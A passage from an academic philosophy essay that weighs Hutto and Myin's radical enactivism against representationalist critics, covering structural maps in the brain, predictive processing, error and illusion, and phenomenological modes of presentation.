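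Norms are in one way a poor test of whether explaining cognition requires content. People state and discuss norms, so Hutto and Myin can allow that following one may involve content while denying that the content is in the brain. Cases involving animals that cannot talk are still harder for them.

Hutto and Myin also say that established scientific practice does not support representationalism. A survey by Luis Favela and Edouard Machery complicates Piccinini's opposite view, that the notion of representation has proved too useful to give up. In *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, Favela and Machery report that neuroscientists and psychologists appear uncertain about which brain activity involves representations. They sketch three possible responses: reform the concept, eliminate it, or explain why it has the features it appears to have. On the last option, the concept's vagueness might even be a virtue,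 because a vague concept can be used across disciplines.

If researchers are unsure when the word "representation" applies, its usefulness does not show that they have discovered states that are true or false. Many may mean only that some activity varies with a stimulus. But their uncertainty is not evidence for Hutto and Myin either, since scientists can be unsure how to apply a concept to hard cases and still use it to pick out something real.

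Eric Thomson, commenting on a post by Hutto and Myin, argues on practical grounds for keeping the existing vocabulary. He says that physiologists measure the information that sensory activity carries, and that a state whose function is to covary with something outside helps to explain behaviour. He adds that psychologists who ignored such states did badly, and asks how Hutto and Myin differ from Skinner. The post already contains part of an answer, since Hutto and Myin accept there that neural activity is sensitive to information and shapes what an organism does.

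### Maps in the brain

The most developed recent proposal is that neural representations work like maps. Paweł Gładziejewski gives four conditions for a structural representation, which *Neural Representations Unobserved* explains with ordinary maps. The map must share the structure of the terrain, so that if one town is west of another, its dot is to the left of the other's dot. This similarity must guide what the user does. It must be able to do so even when the terrain is out of reach, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip around Tokyo. And the user must be able to detect errors, for instance by repeatedly getting lost.

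This proposal is meant to answer the worry that content has no causal effects. If a printer moves a bridge on the map, hikers who rely on the map are less likely to get across the river. Gładziejewski holds that the printer has changed what the map represents, and that the map's content therefore affects whether the hikers cross.

But Myin had argued that a matching structure is enough to explain the behavior, whether or not it has content. Moving the bridge on the map changes both the lines on the paper and the supposed content, so the hikers' trouble cannot show that the content was responsible. Myin adds that language, the only thing everyone agrees has content, does not get it by matching the structure of things.

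Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, thinks this argument proves too much. Biological explanations can be true and useful even though physics and chemistry could in principle account for everything an animal does. Likewise, it helps to know which part of a calculator carries the one, even though an engineer can describe the calculator without mentioning arithmetic. If a structural explanation can coexist with a physical one, he sees no reason why an explanation in terms of content could not coexist with both.

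Raleigh is right that a lower-level explanation does not automatically rule out a higher-level one. But biologists can say what their higher-level facts consist in, and Hutto and Myin doubt that anyone can do this for content. A defender of structural representation can answer that content consists in the similarity between a structure and the world, and in the use of that similarity. A hiker who takes a map of the wrong valley gets lost because the map doesn't match the ground. An explanation of success or failure therefore has to mention how the structure relates to the world, as well as the structure itself. Hutto and Myin accept this, since they allow that brains are sensitive to such correspondences. The remaining dispute is whether a mismatch makes the structure *incorrect* or merely unhelpful.

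It is also uncertain whether brains contain such maps. Neuroscientists often explain how rats navigate with a "cognitive map" in the hippocampus. But *Neural Representations Unobserved* examines single neurons, neural maps and larger patterns of activity, and concludes that none of them meets the conditions. It takes the first condition to require that each relevant part of the neural structure match one part of its target, and that one relation among the parts consistently stand for one relation in the world. Philosophers who favour a looser standard of similarity could resist the conclusion, although a looser standard makes similarity easier to find and less informative.

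### Predictive processing

The case for inner models looks strongest in predictive processing. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses, using a generative model, a model of how things in the world produce those signals. The model has many levels, and each level predicts the activity of the level below. The levels mainly pass prediction error upwards, which is the difference between the predicted signal and the actual one.

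Suppose someone picks up a mug that she takes to be half full. A high level of her model settles on "half full", so a lower level predicts the signals that go with a weight of 400 grams. The mug is in fact full, and the signals from her arm fit a weight of 600 grams, so the error is 200 grams. If the lower level corrects its estimate by half of each error, it moves to 500, then 550, then 575. If her hands were numb with cold, the signals would be less reliable, and the lower level might correct by only a tenth, moving from 400 to 420. The error also reaches the higher level, which can remove it by changing "half full" to "full".

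The brain can also reduce error by acting, which, on this theory, is how it controls movement. Suppose it predicts the signals that her elbow would send if bent at 90 degrees, but the elbow is bent at 60. Bending the arm another 30 degrees removes the error without changing the prediction.

It is hard to describe any of this without content, since the predictions seem to be about the mug and the errors seem to show that the predictions were wrong. Jakob Hohwy holds that the brain must rely on internal representations of the hidden causes of its input, because it cannot compare its estimates directly with the world. Clark compares the process to a game in which one player guesses what another sees as she walks through his living room, and she speaks only when he is wrong. If he guesses that there is a vase of yellow flowers on the table, the error signal might amount to "there is a vase of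 flowers, but they are not yellow". Clark regards that as a rich message with the same kind of content as the guess.

Gładziejewski's conditions strengthen the case because they do not rely on the analogy. The model's structure is supposed to match the causes of sensory input. The model guides action, prediction errors show where it is wrong, and the brain can run it without the usual input when someone imagines or dreams. So a generative model seems to do everything a map does.

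Hutto replies to Hohwy and Clark in *REC: Revolution Effected by Clarification* (2015). If the brain has access only to its own input, as Hohwy holds, it is unclear how its states could be about mugs and not just about patterns of input. Clark describes a brain that is more open to the world, but he takes talk of messages literally, so he needs to explain what gives them content. He could use Millikan's theory, but on that theory a state's content depends on its history, and Hutto argues that history cannot be part of the mechanism that produces behaviour now. In *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, Hutto (2018) also asks how a brain could start guessing about the world.

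In chapter 3 of *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin accept that the brain anticipates but deny that its anticipations have content. They write in their post that well-calibrated neural activity influences what an organism does by keeping it connected to particular features of the world, without representing them. On this view, the states that I labelled "400 grams" and "half full" in the mug example are patterns of activity that prepare the arm for a certain load. When a different load arrives, the patterns change until the arm is adjusted to the mug. The arithmetic is the same, but the units and words come from whoever is describing the system. Anderson, who is closer to Clark than to Hutto, agrees in *Of Bayes and Bullets* at least that evidence for Bayesian processing in the brain does not commit us to Hohwy's interpretation of it.

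Gärtner and Clowes (2017), in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing*, think Hutto is broadly right about Hohwy but not about Clark. Like Buckner, they look beyond natural selection for a process that can fix content. A generative model that predicts badly gets altered, much as selection removes genes that do badly. Every encounter with the world, including the latest, could therefore help to fix what the model's states represent, which would make history part of the working mechanism. They also complain that once Hutto removes the content, only the mathematics of the brain is left, an odd result for a view that emphasizes an organism's dealings with its environment.

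Their proposal deals well with the objection about causes. Raleigh notes that Hutto and Myin were in a weak position to make that objection, since on their own theory an organism's history determines what it is directed at. But error correction is still a form of selection, only faster, so someone who denies that evolution can turn covariance into content will also deny that error correction can. The complaint about mathematics is weaker, because Hutto and Myin do relate neural activity to the world through what it is directed at.

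Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, propose an intermediate position, which they call a modified fictionalism. They consider the view that the content of brain states is purely mathematical, and the view that neural representations are a useful fiction. They argue that the mathematics behind predictive processing already lets us assign content about the world to organisms' internal states. Hutto and Myin could accept such content as a fiction, as long as nobody concludes that the organism's states are literally true or false.

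The two readings make the same predictions about neural activity and behaviour, so the choice between them depends on what else we want explained. The reading with content explains why one state can serve so many purposes. If the woman's model correctly represents the mug as full, that one fact explains why she lifts it smoothly, carries it carefully and answers correctly when asked how much is left. On the contentless reading, the same state prepares her for each of these, but we need a further account of how it comes to support a true answer. The contentless reading does, however, offer an explanation of how anticipation could have begun in creatures that had no hypotheses about hidden causes and needed only to be ready for what usually came next.

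## Error and appearance in minds without content

Representationalists can explain error easily, since a state with content is wrong when the world isn't as the state represents it. Hutto and Myin need another account of what happens when a frog swallows a lead pellet or a person sees something that isn't there.

### Directedness at what is absent

Miłkowski doubts that Hutto and Myin have an account of error. A relation, as logicians use the word, holds only between things that exist. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, give kicking as an example. Nobody can kick a ball that doesn't exist, but people can imagine unicorns or want to meet Santa Claus. Brentano at first posited non-existent objects as the targets of such thoughts, but later attacked this solution. Miłkowski concludes that if content were just a relation between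 an inner state and its target, false content would be impossible. He thinks Hutto and Myin's teleosemiotics, which keeps directedness but drops content, revives an old relational view by reducing directedness to physical contact or covariance.

Unicorns and Santa Claus don't pose a problem for Hutto and Myin, because they come from stories, and stories have content. Absent things that matter to animals, such as the hidden nuts and out-of-sight nest that Schlicht and Starzak mention, are harder to explain. Hutto and Myin describe organisms as "set up to be set off" by what the world offers, but a buried nut can't trigger a response.

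Miłkowski's description of Hutto and Myin's view leaves out function, and a thing can have a function while failing to perform it. For Hutto and Myin, the history that fixes a frog's target is the same whether or not a fly is near. That history took place, so neither term of the relation is missing. They can say something similar about a jay that returns to a cache after a thief has emptied it. They include an individual's own past dealings with its surroundings in the relevant history, along with its ancestors', so the jay can be directed at the food it hid in that spot. This answer doesn't explain how the jay finds the spot, which is a separate problem.

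Appealing to history helps less with Miłkowski's own example, visual hallucination. Some people with impaired vision see bizarre figures that are not there. On Dretske's theory, the activity in their visual pathway has false content because, like the needle of the stuck fuel gauge, it indicates nothing but keeps its function. Fodor reaches the same result without relying on functions. Real figures would cause this activity even if nobody ever hallucinated, but the hallucinations would not occur if real figures did not normally cause the activity. For Fodor, this one-way dependence makes the activity about figures even when none is present.

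Hutto and Myin can accept most of Dretske's story. The neurons are failing to perform their function, and if the person says "there is a man on the stairs", her statement is false. Suppose, though, that after years of these hallucinations she is no longer fooled. She makes no false claim and has no false belief, but a man still appears to her on the stairs. Calling this a malfunction doesn't distinguish it from a malfunction that makes her see a horse, or one that leaves a blank patch. A history of dealing with men and horses might distinguish them, but not if the figure is so strange that neither she nor her ancestors ever met one. A representationalist says that the hallucinations differ in content. Hutto and Myin have to say that they differ in what they are like to undergo, and that this is not a difference in content.

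### Four things called error

The objection is easier to assess if we separate four things that people call error:

1. Malfunction: a part fails to do its job, as when a frog's diseased retina stops responding to small moving things.
2. A miss: every part works, but the organism doesn't get what its behaviour is for. A healthy frog that swallows a lead pellet has missed in this sense, even though its tongue hit the pellet.
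3. Falsehood: someone watches the frog and says "it caught a fly".
4. A registered mistake: the organism itself picks up that something went wrong. A frog that spat out the pellet and ignored the next one would have done this.

In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin write that covariance and "the norms of biological functionality" are all we need to understand basic minds. Those norms account for malfunctions and misses, but falsehood, on their view, requires a practice of making claims. So they can agree with Miłkowski that a theory of mind must allow for error, while denying that a frog's errors ever involve false content.

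In their account of perception, Hutto and Myin draw on Travis, who argued that the senses are "silent". Seeing a street puts a person in touch with the street but, unlike a newspaper report, makes no claim that could be wrong. In a passage from their first book, quoted in Noë's *The enactive approach* (2021), Hutto and Myin say that experiences can "incline or prompt" beliefs and judgements. The beliefs may be false, but the experiences are neither true nor false.

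They treat remembering in the same way. Suppose a dog once rushed at a fox from behind a tree. When the fox next approaches the tree, it partly relives the event and shies away. On Hutto and Myin's account, the reliving doesn't specify when the dog appeared or whose dog it was. It is less clear what they should say if the dog came from the right but the fox relives it coming from the left. If the fox then bolts in the wrong direction, that is a miss, but we explain it by saying that the reliving doesn't match what happened. Representationalists will ask what more a memory needs in order to be inaccurate. In his review of the 2017 book, Thompson complains that Hutto and Myin assert their ideas about imagining and remembering and then return to criticising rival theories.

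A decoy is a simpler test. A hunter floats a wooden duck on a pond, and a passing duck lands beside it. The duck's eyes and brain are working normally, but the landing fails because selection favoured landing beside that shape for the company of other ducks, and there are none here. Hutto and Myin's account can explain the landing well, since the explanation needs only the resemblance and the history that makes ducks respond to it. But the account leaves the duck with two targets, the piece of wood it steers towards and the ducks its behaviour has the function of finding. It is natural to connect them by saying that the duck took the wood for a duck, but Hutto and Myin can't mean that literally. They can say that the wood set off a mechanism for finding ducks, which is clumsier but explains the landing just as well.

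If the duck swims closer, turns away, and is slower to land beside the next decoy, it seems to have registered a mistake. Mark Bickhard, whom Miłkowski counts among those who solved the Hard Problem, ties content to this kind of success and failure. On his theory, the most basic representations indicate what an organism could do next, and each has the implicit content that a certain action would succeed in certain circumstances. If the action fails, the representation was wrong, and an animal can notice the failure without language. Other enactivists, Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, make a related demand in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, where they hold that the norms an organism generates "must somehow be accessible" to the organism itself.

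Hutto and Myin can describe the duck's caution as learning, which they allow in basic minds, but it doesn't fit easily into their division between biological norms and norms of truth. A frog that swallows a pellet fails by a biological standard whether or not it can tell, while norms of truth apply only to creatures that can ask whether something is true. The duck can tell that its landing failed, but it doesn't ask whether anything is true. If Hutto and Myin count this as a purely biological matter, they need to explain how an animal's own sensitivity to failure differs from failure that only an observer could detect. Bickhard's theory allows for that difference, though he still has to show that a failed action makes anything false.

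Visual illusions are a harder problem for Hutto and Myin than decoys are. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are equally long, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in forked tails, and the line with the tails looks longer. It still looks longer to a person who has measured both lines and correctly believes that they are equal. Her eyes are healthy, and she isn't trying to do anything that could fail, so if there is an error here, it seems to be in the experience itself.

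A follower of Travis can deny that the experience itself is mistaken in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines look the way two unequal lines would look, and a person goes wrong only if she takes that look as a sign that their lengths differ. This is consistent and explains why measuring the lines doesn't make the illusion disappear. But it assumes that things look some way to someone. Hutto and Myin accept this, since they write of "a certain way that the world is phenomenally experienced". Other enactivists doubt that radical enactivism allows it.

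### Cognition and wrestling

Matthen, who is not an enactivist, raises a more basic question in his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*. Hutto and Myin say that cognition is interaction, so he asks how it differs from an interaction such as wrestling. If Ann wrestles with Bob, who happens to be the tallest man in Regina, Saskatchewan, she is wrestling with the tallest man in Regina, whether she knows it or not. Matthen says that wrestling, leaving aside any thoughts behind it, is simply interaction and isn't directed at its object in the way that thought is. He compares his question with Aristotle's question of how perception differs from a mere effect of the environment, such as the Sun's warming someone's hair.

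Hutto and Myin can exclude the hair, because no history of selection or learning explains why it warms up in the sun. But function alone is too broad a criterion, because hearts have the function of pumping blood and nobody thinks a heart is directed at blood as a frog is directed at a fly. To exclude hearts, they can use Hutto's description of intentionality, quoted by Schlicht and Starzak, as "an attitude of the whole organism", since a heart is only part of an organism. Matthen guesses that they might count wrestling as a form of cognition, and they probably should, since a good wrestler adjusts to shifts in her opponent's weight faster than she could describe them.

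These answers separate cognition from other interactions, but they leave open whether Bob appears to Ann in any particular way, such as off balance. Matthen thinks a system is directed at things, and not merely in contact with them, because it senses them in some aspect. According to him, Hutto and Myin have to reject this, since they hold that any account of such aspects runs into the Hard Problem. In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) also dispute how Hutto and Satne characterise directedness without content. In their alternative, they emphasise that an organism is sensitive to several affordances, or possibilities for action, at once. Ann might be ready for three different holds, and Bob's bent knee matters to her because it invites one of them.

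### Modes of presentation

Thompson thinks things can appear to an agent in some way without the agent describing or representing them. He calls the way an object appears its mode of presentation. A log across a path might stand out to a runner as something to jump and to a tired walker as somewhere to sit. For Thompson, the mode of presentation is an aspect of the log that is relevant only given the agent's body, skills and needs. It is neither simply the log nor an inner item that stands for it.

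Thompson calls this content, and says that phenomenologists, philosophers who study the structure of experience, have long done the same. He cites Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that skilled people respond directly to what a situation calls for, and that these responses are subject to norms of perception and action. For example, someone looking at a large painting steps back until she can see it properly. Standing too close is a kind of mistake, but nothing about it is false. Thompson accuses Hutto and Myin of treating two questions as one: whether there can be content without correctness conditions, and whether there can be correctness conditions without representations.

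Hutto and Myin had considered this use of the word "content" in their 2017 book and called it "lax and liberal". They thought that talk of nonrepresentational content would only cause confusion, because most analytic philosophers assume that content entails correctness conditions. They took such content to be "simply whatever object a given intentional attitude targets or is directed at". If they are right, the word adds nothing to their own view.

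Thompson replies that this leaves out how the object is presented, which was the point of the phenomenologists' notion. He also thinks it narrow-minded to let analytic philosophers settle the vocabulary of a field that phenomenology has influenced so much. Hutto and Myin have a reasonable case about the word "content", since a debate about whether frogs have content makes no progress if one side means truth conditions and the other means what stands out to a hungry frog. But settling what the word means doesn't show that nothing stands out to the frog, and Thompson is right that they don't argue that nothing does. They mention approvingly the idea of giving up Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference, on which "the morning star" and "the evening star" name the same planet in different ways. As Thompson notes, Frege's distinction concerns language and linguistic thought, so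 dropping it for animals leaves open whether things appear to them in different ways.

Thompson's review came out while Hutto and Myin were writing a post to introduce the book, and they answered it briefly there. They said it identified topics that needed further clarification, but they did not discuss modes of presentation. They mostly defended their method. Thompson had objected that they revise other people's theories instead of building their own, and had called the result "a proposal for an account". They replied that philosophy of mind advances by this kind of tinkering, and described their chapters on perceiving, imagining and remembering as "first pass proofs of concepts". They thus conceded much of what Thompson said about the state of the theory but rejected his view of how to improve it.

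In the post, Hutto and Myin say that basic intentionality lacks correctness conditions "conceived of in representational terms". That phrase may leave room for agreement with Thompson, who says almost exactly the same about modes of presentation. But Hutto and Myin also say that basic cognition requires only that a creature be sensitive to things, not that it "be aware of those things as such". On that view, a frog could be directed at a fly without the fly appearing to it in any way.

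### How the world shows up

Noë thinks that the main problem for any theory of mind is presence, the fact that the world shows up for us. Someone who looks at a tomato sees only its front, but she senses that the whole tomato is there. On Noë's theory, she senses this because she knows, in a practical way, that she could bring the back into view by moving. Hutto first proposed radical enactivism in 2005 as a correction to this theory, which he thought was still too close to representationalism. Noë's 2021 paper was his first public response to Hutto and Myin.

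Noë argues that Hutto and Myin avoid the problem. He says that their claims, taken literally, imply that nothing shows up for an animal without language. He compares their view with Descartes's, which has three stages: objects stimulate the body, the stimulation produces sensations such as colours and pains, and habitual judgements connect these sensations with the outside world. Experiences that merely "incline or prompt" beliefs seem to him to belong to the second stage. He also thinks that an organism "set up to be set off" is more like a robot than an animal that does things.

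Noë objects to a central inference in Hutto and Myin's first book. They argue that a creature can watch a sunset without inner structures that represent it, which Noë does not dispute. But they also conclude that the watching itself has no content. Noë says this follows only if nobody can experience a sunset unless something in the head represents one, and he regards that assumption as the chief dogma of the views that enactivists oppose.

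Hutto and Myin don't need the dogma, because their arguments about covariance and function apply to whole animals as well as to brains. If selection can't make a neural state true or false, it can't make a frog's watching true or false either. This doesn't mean that nothing appears to the frog, unless things can appear only through something true or false, and Noë himself doesn't believe that. His objection about reference is stronger. The 2013 book defines content in terms of "either reference, truth, or accuracy", so for Hutto and Myin a frog that is directed at a fly doesn't refer to it. They can use selection to explain why the frog responds to flies, but that doesn't explain what it is for a fly to be present to the frog.

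*Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world*, their reply in the same journal later in 2021, answers the charge that radical enactivism denies all three. It also clarifies radical enactivism's arguments and positive commitments, and compares the view with Noë's. Noë's theory is open to criticism too. In 2004 he wrote that a sensation has "genuine representational content" only if the perceiver uses sensorimotor knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether he can explain such knowledge without relying on the notion of representation he rejects.

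Hutto and Myin have a problem that Noë doesn't share. They hold that an organism can be directed at the world without having any experience, so directedness can't by itself explain presence. They appeal instead to activity, saying that what it is like to see or taste something belongs to the activity of seeing or tasting it. Matthen answers with a remark by Jesse Prinz, which Hutto and Myin themselves quote. Prinz says that it is hard to understand why brain states feel a certain way, and that adding bits of the environment doesn't make it easier. The remark also counts against Noë if he means his theory to explain why there is experience at all.

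Enactivists also disagree about what organisms enact. Thompson and Varela held that living beings bring forth a world. Noë used to disagree, insisting that we make experience and not the world. He now thinks the difference is smaller than he supposed, since acting in a situation helps to make it what it is. Thompson (2025) compares the two ideas in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*.

### Disagreements that a definition does not settle

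If everyone used "content" only for what can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate, Thompson could accept that basic cognition has no content, and so could Noë, who thinks the term is best avoided anyway. Representationalists could not, because they think the experience of the Müller-Lyer lines is inaccurate in this sense. The definition would only make their disagreement with Hutto and Myin clearer.

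The enactivists would still disagree about appearances. Matthen reports that for Hutto and Myin, ways of experiencing are nothing but ways of responding. On that view, the log's looking like a seat to the tired walker is simply her readiness to sit on it, and they could accept modes of presentation without giving anything up. Thompson would presumably say that she is ready to sit because of how the log appears. The person who has measured the two lines would bet that they are equal and cut two pieces of string to the same length, but one line still looks longer to her. Hutto and Myin could say that she has an inclination to judge otherwise and resists it. Defining "content" doesn't settle whether that inclination is all there is to the look.

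Thompson would also disagree with Hutto and Myin about where an organism's norms come from. They rely heavily on natural selection. Thompson says that enactivists in his tradition have long argued that selection is not enough, and that Hutto and Myin ignore these arguments. His tradition starts from the organism's present activity of keeping itself alive, and he also holds that some norms of perception don't reduce to biological norms. Suppose a new mutation lets a bacterium feed on an industrial chemical that none of its ancestors ever met, and it swims towards the chemical for the first time. Thompson can say that the chemical already matters to the bacterium, because it needs food to keep going. If directedness depends on the past, it is hard to see how the bacterium could be directed at the chemical yet, since neither it nor its ancestors have any history with it.
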